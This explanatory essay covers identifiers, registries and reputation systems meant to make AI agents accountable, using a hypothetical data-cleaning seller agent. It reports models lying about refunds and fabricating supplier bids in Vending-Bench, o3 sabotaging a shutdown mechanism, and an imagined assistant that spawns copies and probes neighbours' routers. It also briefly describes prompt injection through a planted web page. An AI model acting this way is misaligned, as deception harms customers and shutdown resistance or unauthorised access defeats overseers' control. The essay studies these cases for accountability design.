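# Agent identifiers and reputation systems as ways to make AI agents sanctionable

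## What it takes to sanction an AI agent

Agent identifiers and reputation systems are proposed tools for dealing with AI agents that misbehave. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions in the world, such as buying, messaging or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent identifier is a label, usually with cryptographic protection, that lets others recognise an agent and look up information about it. A reputation system collects reports of past conduct under that label, so that people and other agents can decide whom to deal with. Online marketplaces have long used accounts and ratings to help people trade with strangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described identity and accountability mechanisms for AI agents as being at an early stage of development, and said it was too soon to know whether they would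 work at scale.

Agent identifiers and reputation systems aim to make AI agents sanctionable, meaning that a penalty or exclusion can reach them and either change their later conduct or prevent a repetition. People who cheat get a bad reputation, and others can refuse to deal with them. But an AI agent's operator can copy it, alter it or restart it under another name, and a penalty may then have no effect.

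An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who has to answer for it. An agent's configuration is the set of parts that determine how it behaves: its model, instructions, tools, memory and the software that connects them. Definitions of "agent" vary. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an ISO standard that describes an "automated entity" that senses its environment and acts "to achieve its goals", which is arguably broad enough to include a thermostat.

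### A seller that sometimes delivers nothing

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that sells data cleaning. A customer uploads a list of 40,000 addresses, full of duplicates and misspelt towns, and pays 200 dollars in advance for a clean file. The agent fills most orders like this, but sometimes it keeps the money, sends nothing and goes on taking new orders.

The company may have planned this as a fraud, or a bug may be losing orders. Or the model, instructed to maximise the account balance, may have skipped the job because that raises the balance. The customer can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the file doesn't arrive.

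AI models have cheated for profit in simulations without being told to. In Vending-Bench, a test run by the company Andon Labs, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists failed deliveries and customers' refund demands among the troubles in the newer version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of 500 dollars into about 8,017. It also lied to customers about refunds, according to Andon Labs' account, which the business magazine Inc. relayed in a newsletter. It offered one customer 3.50 dollars back and then reconsidered. The newer Claude Opus 5 reached a mean balance of 11,182 dollars while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Because these were simulations, the results are evidence that models can behave this way, but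 only weak evidence of how often they would do so with real customers.

A customer cheated by a human freelancer can ask for the money back, post a bad review, complain to the marketplace, warn friends or sue. Most of these options depend on the freelancer still being around under a name that people know. It is hard and expensive for a person to change their face, papers and circle of acquaintances. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls this "identity friction" and points out that AI agents lack it. If the company restarts the seller agent under a new name, a bad review of the old name no longer warns other customers.

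### Norms, sanctions and the reputation loop

The seller agent has broken the norm that whoever takes payment delivers the goods. A norm is an expectation about conduct that a group shares and enforces, and a sanction is a penalty or exclusion that somebody imposes for breaking one. Leibo and colleagues theorize that sanctions are the main mechanism that keeps norms in force. For AI agents, they mention material sanctions such as control over an agent's access to communication networks, or a bank account that deactivates when it runs empty.

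A group can sanction a member without a court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the example of Cephu, a hunter whose own band sanctioned him. Any member, even one of the lowest status, could apply the sanction in ordinary dealings, and it ended when Cephu rejoined the band. Under the proposed equivalent for AI agents, each trading partner would limit an agent's standing after a verified breach, in proportion to the breach, and restore it once the agent had made amends. This is harder with AI agents because an agent could return under a new identity, which Cephu could not do.

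Reputation, the form of sanction that strangers can use, is a summary of past conduct, tied to an identifier, that others consult before dealing with the identifier's holder. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a kind of capital, because a good record brings in future orders. It separates the level of a reputation (how good the ratings are) from its maturity (how much evidence supports them). It assumes that business grows with both, so a 4.9 average over 3,000 jobs would bring in more orders than the same average over twelve.

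Reputation works as a loop. In the seller's case it runs like this:

1. The seller does something that somebody can observe. The file arrives, or it doesn't.
2. The customer or the marketplace records the outcome under the seller's name.
3. Later customers read the record.
4. They give the seller their business or take it elsewhere.
5. The seller adjusts its conduct, and the next customer observes the result.

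Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe a fuller version of this loop, with separate stages for credibility and trust, and stress that it serves both to inform and to punish. On eBay, it helps buyers estimate how a stranger will behave, and sellers with strong histories get higher prices. Uber punishes drivers by removing those whose ratings drop below a threshold. Buyers can use a seller's record to protect themselves even if the seller never improves, but the record disciplines the seller only if every stage of the loop is completed.

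How much observation is enough? Hu and colleagues cite a result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who modelled communities in which people help those known to have helped others. Cooperation holds up only if

q > c / b,

where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the one who receives help. If cleaning the file costs the seller 150 dollars and a clean file is worth 300 to the customer, the threshold is one half, so reputations would have to be known in more than half of all dealings. The model concerns unpaid favours, so for a paid job this is only a rough guide. It does show why a record that few people read supports little good conduct.

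The adjustment at the end of the loop depends on comparing what the seller gains by cheating with what it loses from a bad report. With the same invented figures, an honest job leaves the seller 50 dollars and a dishonest one leaves it 200. Cheating therefore gains 150 dollars, and it stops paying once a bad report loses the seller more than three future orders. This comparison is enough for a human freelancer, because the person who keeps the money also decides whether to do the work. With the seller agent, the company keeps the money, but the agent decides, job by job, whether to deliver. Gatta and colleagues write of "the agent or the entity controlling it" and give their model a single decision-maker. That is reasonable for studying when cheating pays, but it leaves open which of the two the loss must affect.

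### Which step each proposal repairs

Proposals for agent infrastructure come in three main parts, and each part mends a different break in the loop.

A lasting identifier makes it possible to record an agent's misconduct. Without one, the customer's complaint cannbe linked to the agent, and the next customer cannot tell that the same agent failed to deliver last week. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) aims to solve practical problems of this kind, such as an investigator not knowing whom to investigate after an incident.

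An interaction record shares each customer's observations with all the others. If one customer pays an agent 200 dollars and gets nothing, later customers can find this out before they pay. But the record is only as reliable as the reports it contains, and it omits any non-delivery that nobody reports.

The link to a principal matters for the last step, adjustment, because it puts the cost on a party that can change the agent. It also gives the customer someone to ask for a refund and, if necessary, to sue. Without this link, the whole market could learn from an identifier and a record that the seller agent is unreliable, while those who control it have no reason to worry.

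### Three meanings of "sanctionable"

The word "sanction" can refer to three different effects, so two people can agree on all the facts about the seller agent and still disagree about whether anyone can sanction it.

One way a sanction can work is by deterring the agent. The seller agent delivers the file because it expects to lose orders if it doesn't. For this to happen, the agent has to know about the possible sanction when it makes the decision, perhaps from memory or by looking up its own rating, and the loss has to hinder its goals. Arbel and colleagues think an agent need not be conscious or respect the law, so long as the consequences help or hinder its goals and it learns of them while operating. Many agents would not meet these conditions. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit together, notes that many agents keep no memory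 between interactions, so an agent may not know in one round that it was sanctioned in the round before. A low rating would not deter a seller agent that starts every job with no memory and never sees its rating.

Another is deterrence of the principal. The company loses orders, or has to pay back the 200 dollars plus damages, so it changes the agent. It might swap the model, rewrite the instructions or add a program that blocks new orders until the old file has gone out. This can work even if the agent doesn't register any of it as a penalty, but customers must be able to find the company, and the company must have money to lose and know how to repair the fault. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart, and never the employee, when an employee goes on a murderous rampage, and they argue that even careful principals will often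 be unable to foresee or watch what their agents do. The point about foresight is strong, but the comparison is weaker because Wal-Mart cannot rewrite its employees, whereas the company can rewrite the seller agent or switch it off once it knows about the missing files.

The remaining effect is incapacitation, which stops the agent from repeating the harm by removing its ability to act. If the marketplace closes the seller's account, or the payment provider stops forwarding money, the next customer can't prepay, whether or not anyone feels remorse or fear. Johnson similarly holds that sanctions deter agents with memory and operators who pay attention, but only contain memoryless agents and unresponsive operators. His simulation never applied the sanctions, so this design principle is untested. Exclusion contains an agent only if the agent can be recognised when it comes back.

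Leibo and colleagues list four functions of a sanction: deterrence, retribution, removal of a faulty AI (incapacitation), and reform. Retribution may satisfy the customer's wish for justice, but it does not get the files delivered. Reform, in which the agent learns from the correction, belongs with the agent or the principal, depending on who does the correcting.

If the company adds "keep your rating above 4.8" to the agent's instructions and deliveries improve, the company has responded to the rating by reconfiguring the agent. This doesn't show that the agent itself cares about its reputation. A cleaner test is to keep the model, instructions, tools and software the same and vary only what the agent can find out about its own record and the consequences of a bad one. The pressure is working on the agent if it then delivers more reliably, and on the principal if deliveries improve only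 after somebody at the company intervenes.

### Pressure on the agent or on the people behind it

When the files start arriving after a run of bad reviews, the customer cannot see whether the agent changed its conduct or the company changed the agent. This may not matter much as long as a solvent and attentive company is responsible for the agent, but it matters a great deal when there is no such company. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner has died. A seller agent in that position would be a principal-less agent, one for which no responsible person or organisation exists or can be found. Deterring the principal would then be impossible, so the customer would have to rely on excluding the agent, or on the agent itself having some reason to deliver.

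The main question about identifiers, records and links to principals is whether they restore reputational pressure on the agent or shift it to humans. Some designs openly shift it to humans. In *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing economies of autonomous agents, every agent inherits a tie to a human principal from whoever created it, and the consequences of misconduct "flow to the human principal". These consequences include a lower reputation, the loss of a stake (money deposited in advance) and the freezing of the agent. Freezing also keeps the agent out of the market, whoever bears the loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise holds that sanctions affect an agent's conduct through the legal person behind it, and treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes what an agent does next.

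Others want the agent itself to face the consequences. Arbel and colleagues argue that today's agents already respond to incentives and that the law should use this. Gatta and colleagues ask whether an agent "fears to lose" its reputation, and whether that would be enough to make it behave. Hu and colleagues think agents built on language models lack what reputation needs to work on them at all.

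## What an agent identifier is and what it contains

A customer who complains about a missing address file has to say which agent took the money. An identifier, in the strict sense, is a string of characters that refers to only one agent, for instance "listclean-seller:48213". The string alone is weak evidence of who sent a message, because anyone can copy it. Proposals for agent infrastructure therefore add proofs, permissions and endorsements, and discussions of "agent identity" often don't distinguish these from the identifier itself.

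### Identifier, authentication, authorisation, certification

Authentication proves that whoever presents an identifier also controls it. It usually relies on a pair of keys. The company generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes beside the identifier. When a customer connects, the customer's software sends a random number, the seller agent's software signs it with the private key, and the customer's software checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who has copied the identifier but not the private key fails the check. The check establishes only control of the key, so any software the company connects to the key will pass.

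Authorisation determines what the holder may do. The seller agent might be allowed to accept orders up to 500 dollars but not to move money out of the company's account. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request reveals little about whether a service should grant it. A service can also check an agent's authority without learning who gave the agent that authority.

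A certification is a third party's signed claim about the holder, such as an auditor's statement that the seller agent delivered all of 100 test orders. Its reliability depends on the auditor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe (later TrustARC), a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The paper cites evidence from 2009 that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

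The seller agent could pass all of these checks and still keep the 200 dollars.

### An ID for every instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. The ID contains an identifier and attributes, which can be any information relevant to the instance. An instance is roughly one chat session, meaning a context window (the text available to the model) and the user who started it. Two people who ask the same chatbot for help are using two instances. The paper assigns IDs at this level because instances of the same system can behave very differently. One may have been given harmful instructions by its user or hijacked by an attacker, while the rest work normally.

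This unit fits the seller agent badly. If the company opens a fresh context window for every order, every order gets a new instance with a new identifier, and the complaint about the missing file is recorded against an instance that stopped running when the job ended. The working definition does not account for memory, but the proposal offers a way around the problem with a two-part identifier, system_identifier:instance_identifier, whose first part is the same for all instances of a system. Attributes can likewise describe a single instance, all the instances of one user, or every instance of a given version. The broader levels matter most for reputation, because the next customer will deal with a different instance from the one that failed the last customer.

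The attributes fall into four kinds:

- behaviour, such as earlier incidents
- properties, such as test results or a system card (the developer's public description of the system)
- context, such as the instructions the instance has received or its external memory
- relationships to other instances, such as the ones it has created

Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, start by including in an agent's ID a system card, a database of the system's incidents, and links to "ancestor" and "descendant" instances. They illustrate the links with a telephone scam in which an agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several deployers, and each one calls victims. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with every call, so investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They acknowledge that a user who copies the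 text of one session into another by hand leaves no link.

Online services, users and other agents would receive an agent's ID during an interaction, while auditors and regulators might obtain it later from records. A deployer could hide some attributes from some readers, for instance by showing the user's identity only to government authorities. Deciding who should see the agent's instructions is harder, because the same text may contain both an attack that a trading partner ought to know about and the user's private details.

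A reader also needs to know that the ID is genuine. Somebody might alter it in transit, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a real ID to a different instance. Chan and colleagues think existing tools can address these problems, with encrypted connections to prevent alteration, digital signatures to prevent forgery, and provenance standards to bind an ID to a particular output. None of these tools ensures that the contents are true. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so even a genuine link to the card would have led to an outdated document. If the company runs the seller agent on its own machines, it would presumably write most of the ID itself.

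Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to show an ID to come from the other side of the transaction. Governments could require IDs for large payments. Online services could slow down agents without IDs, or let agents with IDs skip the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep bots out. Large firms could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. The precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without central enforcement after browsers and search engines began to favor it. In the case of the seller agent, the payment provider has the most leverage, because without the provider the agent could not collect a prepayment and keep it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and they would let agents without IDs go on using services.

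### What IP addresses and API keys miss

Online services already keep labels for the programs that visit them. An IP address, the number that routes traffic to a device, can change over time, and several people can share one. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service. An OAuth token lets a program act through a user's account with the user's permission. Chan and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on infrastructure, accept that keys and tokens help to attribute incidents at one service. But if the seller agent cheats on one marketplace and then starts selling on another, its tokens don't connect its activity on the two. Tokens also don't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it, or cover dealings between two agents.

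Careless handling of credentials makes the labels even less informative. If a person gives an agent their own password, the agent's actions may look to the service like the person's. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, warned in August 2026 against sharing credentials and relying on long-lived API keys.

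An agent ID would link complaints from different marketplaces. It would also allow action against a single agent, just as an operating system's process numbers allow an administrator to stop one program and leave the rest running.

But a lasting label also helps attackers. Suppose a log of the seller agent's activity leaks. An attacker can see that the agent handles a lot of money and often fetches postal data from one website. The attacker then plants a prompt injection on that site, which is hidden text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and the agent sends out its customers' addresses or makes a payment. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes this kind of attack and also warns of stolen IDs. A thief with the seller's key could use the seller's reputation to collect prepayments, and the complaints would be recorded against the seller. For that reason, *IDs for AI Systems*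 advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Agents' requests can reveal private information about the people behind them, even when nobody steals anything. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service that can link this request to the same person's other requests learns more about what they want and what they are hiding than it would from a list of the airline websites they visited.

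### Registries and domain names

Designs for agent identifiers differ mainly in who issues the identifiers, which largely determines how hard it is to forge one or get a second.

In a registry, an organisation assigns each identifier once and answers queries about it. One body can do all of this, or several can share the work, as in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory of internet names. In DNS, a central body sets policy, registry operators keep the master lists, and competing registrars sell names to the public.

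Several companies want to use domain names to identify agents. Under the Agent Name Service, an agent's owner uses an existing domain name, and certificates confirm which key belongs to that name. A companion proposal, DNS-AID, lets owners publish descriptions of their agents in DNS records, according to Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*. A third design, DNSid, would tie a lasting agent identity to a domain name. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocol, has joined the advisory council of the group behind DNSid. GoDaddy sells domain names and DNSid's parent company runs registries for them, so both stand to gain if every agent needs a domain name.

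To pass as the seller agent, a forger would have to steal its private key, take over its domain, or trick an organisation that issues certificates. Getting a second identity is much easier, since a new domain name usually costs less than 20 dollars a year. The money taken for a single undelivered order would pay for ten of them.

### Decentralised identifiers with signed credentials

A decentralised identifier, or DID, does without the registrar. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe the parts, which in the seller's case would work together as follows:

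1. The company generates a key pair and creates the DID from the public key. It needs nobody's permission.
2. It publishes a short document in a shared registry, generally a blockchain, giving the public key and the places where others can reach the agent.
3. An issuer, such as an auditor, signs a credential that makes a claim about this DID.
4. The seller agent presents the credential. The customer's software checks the issuer's signature, checks that the agent controls the DID, and looks in the registry to see whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

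Ramil and colleagues prefer this to central issuance because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, across platforms that do not trust each other and share no registrar. A forger needs the seller's private key to use its DID, and either the issuer's key or an easily fooled issuer to fake the credential.

A second DID costs almost nothing to create. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models "at negligible cost". A new DID without credentials therefore shows a customer only that somebody generated a key. Only credential issuers can make identities scarce, for example if an auditor certifies each company only once. The design removes the central registrar but leaves customers dependent on whoever signs the credentials.

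### Identity anchored in hardware

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes to make identities scarce by tying them to physical devices. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Drake submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It combines a federated registry modeled on DNS with security chips that hold a key installed at the factory.

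To enrol the seller agent, the company would have the agent's machine prove to a registrar that it contains such a chip. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate against a list of accepted makers, and a registry operator checks that the chip isn't already used for another identity. The registrar then issues login tokens in a common format, which online services can verify with software they already have. A forger would have to corrupt a manufacturer or registrar, or extract the key from the chip, which Drake treats as impossible.

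Drake's headline claim is that N identities require N devices. Whether that is true depends on where the key sits:

| Trust tier | Where the key sits | What a second identity takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip (TPM) in the machine | Another chip |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | Another card or key |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Another device, though proof of this varies by maker |
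| Virtual | A simulated chip on a virtual machine | Nothing physical, for whoever controls the host software |
| Declared | Ordinary software | A new key, at almost no cost |

Many agents run in cloud services without their own security chip, and Drake admits them at the lower tiers. The protection then depends on customers and marketplaces refusing those tiers or treating them with suspicion. Even the upper tiers stop only large-scale fraud. If a USB security key costs 50 dollars, 10,000 false identities cost half a million dollars, but the seller agent can buy four new names with one customer's prepayment.

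The chip also identifies a device, whatever software is running on it. An identity need not be traceable to a person. Drake designs the system for non-human entities and writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required", so an agent with no principal could enrol and build up a record.

The draft makes identities permanent. A lost device or a disputed nickname can become invalid, but the identity and its history remain. Drake compares the registry to a birth certificate office and leaves policing to others. The complaints against the seller agent therefore stay on file permanently, and each marketplace decides whether to turn the agent away.

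### A hash of the model

Some identifiers cover only one part of an agent, such as its model. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different string. A hash of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, therefore identifies an exact version of the model. Anyone who has the file can calculate the hash, so no authority has to issue it.

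The hash is both too broad and too narrow to identify the seller agent. Every agent that runs on the same model shares the hash, so an honest translation service could have the same one as the cheating seller. Yet a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash and requires only computing time. The hash also leaves out the agent's instructions, and an instruction to maximise the account balance may have caused the cheating. If the company rents a model whose developer keeps the weights secret, neither the company nor the customer can calculate the hash.

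The company can easily publish the hash of a well-tested model and run another one. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for recording the hash only as a note in the agent's file, with no check at run time that would reveal a swap. OPAQUE, a firm that sells protected computing, similarly argues that having the weights of an openly available model does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that OPAQUE developed TRACE, a format for hardware-backed records of the software, policies and tools that an agent used. Such evidence would make a false statement about the model harder to sustain, but it would not show a customer whether the seller intends to deliver.

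### Where the standards stood after IETF 127

Companies and the trade press use the word "standard" loosely. Techzine's article calls both DNS-AID and the Agent Name Service open standards, though both were IETF drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless a newer version replaces it. It gains standing when an IETF working group adopts it, and it becomes a standard only after further review and approval. Drake's document was still an individual draft. Its April 2026 version was intended for the standards track, but the May version was intended only for "Experimental" status and was due to expire on 24 November. The web standards body W3C has standardised DIDs, but as a general format that is not specific to AI agents.

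The IETF held its 127th meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. According to Flanagan, identifying AI agents was a recurring theme, but the discussion was still about basic questions. A joint session brought together the OAuth working group, which handles authorisation, and WIMSE, which works on the identity of running software. Participants discussed how loosely OAuth's identifiers have distinguished a piece of software from a particular running instance of it. A service that meets a sub-agent has to decide whether it needs to identify the software or the running instance, and so do the seller agent's customers.

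Another session, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), was about tracing what agents do on someone's behalf. It was a "birds of a feather" session, the IETF's format for an initial discussion. The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of scope and charter. A similar session in July had considered whether to set up a working group on communication between agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, the chairs said the aim was to decide on a charter, not to design protocols.

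Work on authentication is further along. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a working group, Web Bot Auth, that is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. This could stop an impostor from posing as the seller agent's software, but it would not provide a history of missing files.

In the United States, NIST was still collecting baseline requirements, including how to identify agents and tell them apart from people. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST had received around 650 responses to a February concept paper, and that more respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to create new ones.

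### The seller agent's record

No adopted standard prescribes what the seller agent's ID must contain. The following invented record combines elements of the designs above.

| Entry | Content | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | listclean-seller:48213 | The registry that assigned it |
| Public key | Current key, in use since 4 May 2026 | The registry; customers can test it by asking for a signature |
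| Deployer | The company that runs the agent | The registry, after checking the company's domain name |
| Model | Name and version; no hash, because the developer keeps the weights secret | The company |
| Tools | File storage, postal database, payment account | The company |
| Authority | May accept orders up to 500 dollars; may not withdraw money | The company, with limits that the payment provider enforces |
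| Hardware | Virtual chip | The registrar |
| Certificate | Delivered 100 of 100 test orders in March 2026 | An auditor |
| Related agents | Two sub-agents that remove duplicates | The company |
| Incidents | Link to a database: 9 complaints of non-delivery in 412 orders | The marketplace |
| Principal | The company's legal identity, which a trusted intermediary discloses if there is a legal claim | The intermediary |

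A customer about to prepay 200 dollars would do best to start with the incidents. The auditor saw 100 deliveries out of 100, but the agent may have behaved differently under test, or the company may have changed it since March. The incident link helps only if it belongs to "listclean-seller" as a whole, because number 48213 may have handled just one order. Several of the other entries are the company's own statements, which a dishonest company could make up.

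The company could also keep the first line of the record and replace the model behind it. The key would still produce valid signatures, but the 412 past orders would be the work of the old model.

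## What counts as the same agent

Whether those 412 orders are still useful to a customer depends on whether the record describes the company or the model. A record of the company stays intact when the model is replaced, but if the record describes the model, the new model has no history and the 9 complaints belong to software that no longer runs there. The identifier can't settle this, because it refers to whatever its issuer chose to label.

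### Six things a rating could describe

The question of what counts as the same agent rarely comes up with people, because a person's name, face, memory and habits all come in one body. It makes little difference which of them a bad review of a freelancer mentions. For AI agents, Hu and colleagues distinguish the "container", meaning the name, web address or digital wallet that others see, from the configuration that produces the behaviour. An operator can replace any part of the configuration without changing the container.

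| What the rating describes | What a bad rating would mean | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every agent that runs this exact model is suspect | Honest agents of other companies share the rating |
| Running instance | This one session cheated | The session has usually ended before anyone reads the rating |
| Persona (the name and character the model presents) | Customers should avoid "Lisa from ListClean" | Any other model can play Lisa |
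| Whole configured system | This combination of model, instructions, tools, memory and software tends to fail | Every update makes it a slightly different system |
| Account | Whoever holds this login or key has let customers down | The holder can run something else behind it tomorrow |
| Owning entity | This company runs agents that cheat | One bad agent and nine good ones get the same rating |

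Like the model hash, the weights are a poor choice because too many agents share them and they leave out the instructions. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which the majority relied on three model families, and an experiment in which assigning a model a different persona, with no change to the weights, made its output up to six times as toxic. The persona isn't very stable, though, because models drift away from their trained character in ordinary use. One group of researchers found that therapy-style and philosophical conversations sped up the drift about sevenfold.

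The sensible choice among the six depends on what people want the rating to do, and none of them is the "real" agent. A customer who wants to predict whether the file will arrive needs a record of the configured system, which will handle the order. A marketplace that wants to put pressure on the company needs a record of the company, but to keep the seller out it has to act on the account. If the aim is to deter the agent itself, it is less clear which unit to sanction.

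### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banking rules tie a payment to a known customer. In the seller agent's case, it lets the customer with the missing file find out whom to sue. Nobody needs to know how many agents the company runs, as long as the complaint reaches the right company.

Thick identity sorts AI entities into separate, lasting units, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues favor it because they want the law to give agents incentives directly. An incentive works only if it gets in the way of the goals behind the misbehavior, so the boundary of each unit has to follow the goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna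 doesn't deter Betty. But if the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything Betty does, and only punishing both of them works.

A marketplace could make the same mistake with the seller by blocking one running copy while the other copies keep earning money for the same bank account. If all the copies aim to increase that account's balance, the block causes them only a small financial loss.

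Nobody has a reliable way to draw the boundaries between one AI agent and another. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out many small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. It is unclear how many agents were involved.

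Counting agents normally means counting bodies, but AI agents have none. A single conversation can run on chips in several data centres. It is unclear whether a copy of an agent must include only the weights, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far. When one agent splits into two branches, each may keep a different part of what the original knew and wanted, so neither has a clear claim to be the original. When models from different companies work together closely, the group may act more like one agent than any of its members does. Instances can also disappear before anyone asks about them. And an operator can replace the parts of a long-running agent one by one until nothing of the first version is left, as in the Ship of Theseus.

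Arbel and colleagues define an agent as a bundle of goals and beliefs that work together to produce action. The definition is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, hard to apply. Researchers can inspect a model's weights but don't understand most of what they mean, so they have to infer goals from behavior, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues would avoid this difficulty by creating a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, whose property would give the AIs running it a reason to sort themselves into coherent units.

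Thick identity matters most for deterring the agent, since thin identity is enough to deter the company. Neither kind lets a customer predict whether the next file will arrive, because two agents with the same goal can differ greatly in competence.

### The owner changes the model overnight

On Monday the seller agent runs on a model that delivers almost every file. That night the company replaces the model with a cheaper one, but the agent's name, key, domain and rating stay the same.

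Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering when an operator does it silently, and they point out that similar changes happen all the time without bad intent. Companies that rent out models update them, often without notice, which also changes the agents built on them. Several current designs allow such changes. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent presents a card written by its operator, and the protocol deliberately hides the agent's inner workings. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, ties identity to a wallet address, so the operator can replace everything behind the wallet and keep the ratings.

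If the record describes the configured system, that record ended on Monday night, when the company replaced the model. But the same company chose both models and still decides whether to refund customers. So a customer can reasonably keep using the old record as evidence about refunds but not about deliveries, though a single star rating combines the two.

The swap doesn't help the company escape a sanction, either, because its name is still on the account and new complaints will lower the same rating. The company does gain time, during which customers pay because of work that another model did.

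### One copy in a thousand cheats

Now suppose the company runs a thousand copies of the seller agent, each with the same model and instructions. Each copy takes 20 orders. One copy delivers none of its orders, and the rest deliver all of theirs. A shared rating would show 20 failures in 20,000 orders, or 99.9 percent delivered, while separate ratings would show that all 20 failures came from one copy.

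Which of these is fairer depends on why the copy failed. If it read hidden instructions in a customer's file and stored them in its own memory, the fault belongs to that copy, and the instance-level identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would let the company find it and shut it down. But if any copy would have failed on those 20 orders, say because they all came in an unusual file format, the fault lies in the shared configuration, and the 999 good ratings are partly luck. Shutting down the copy that happened to receive the orders would then achieve very little.

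Arbel and colleagues see evidence that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, which would mean that penalising one copy could matter to the others. They draw on an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

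This is weak evidence for a system of sanctions. The first change of wording had that effect in o3 but not in the other models tested, and models react to wording for many reasons. Being shut down also differs from losing stars in a rating. The seller's copies may or may not treat one another's ratings as their own, and the company could probably change this with a sentence in their instructions.

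### One name, several agents

The seller's record lists two sub-agents that remove duplicates. There might also be one that takes payments and another that coordinates the rest. Such agent swarms already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. A customer who deals with a named agent cannot tell whether its answers come from one model or many.

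Suppose the payment agent records the 200 dollars but never passes on the order. The cleaning agents have done nothing wrong, since they never received the order. A rating of the whole service suits the customer, who bought a clean file. The company needs records for each agent to find the fault, and so does a court if another firm supplied the payment agent.

Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that the reliability of a service can't be worked out from ratings of its sub-agents, because a group of models can become unstable even when each behaves well alone. In the example, both agents could pass every test and still lose orders between them. A rating attached to the visible name at least covers such failures. But if the company also uses the faulty payment agent behind a second name, customers there have no way of knowing about the complaints.

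### An imitation under another name

A rival studies the seller agent and builds "listclean-express", which writes the same kind of messages and cleans files about equally well. The rival doesn't need access to the weights. Hu and colleagues cite research that reproduced the function of machine-learning models only by querying them and collecting the answers. They call it "fork laundering" when someone clones a trusted agent and modifies it, because the clone benefits from the original's credibility without carrying over its history.

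The clone can't sign with the seller's key, so a customer who checks the key and reads the record will see a new agent with no orders. Customers who rely on its manner, or on its claim to be "the same agent", may still prepay. A swapped model passes the key check and the clone doesn't, so in that respect the clone is less dangerous to a system of identifiers.

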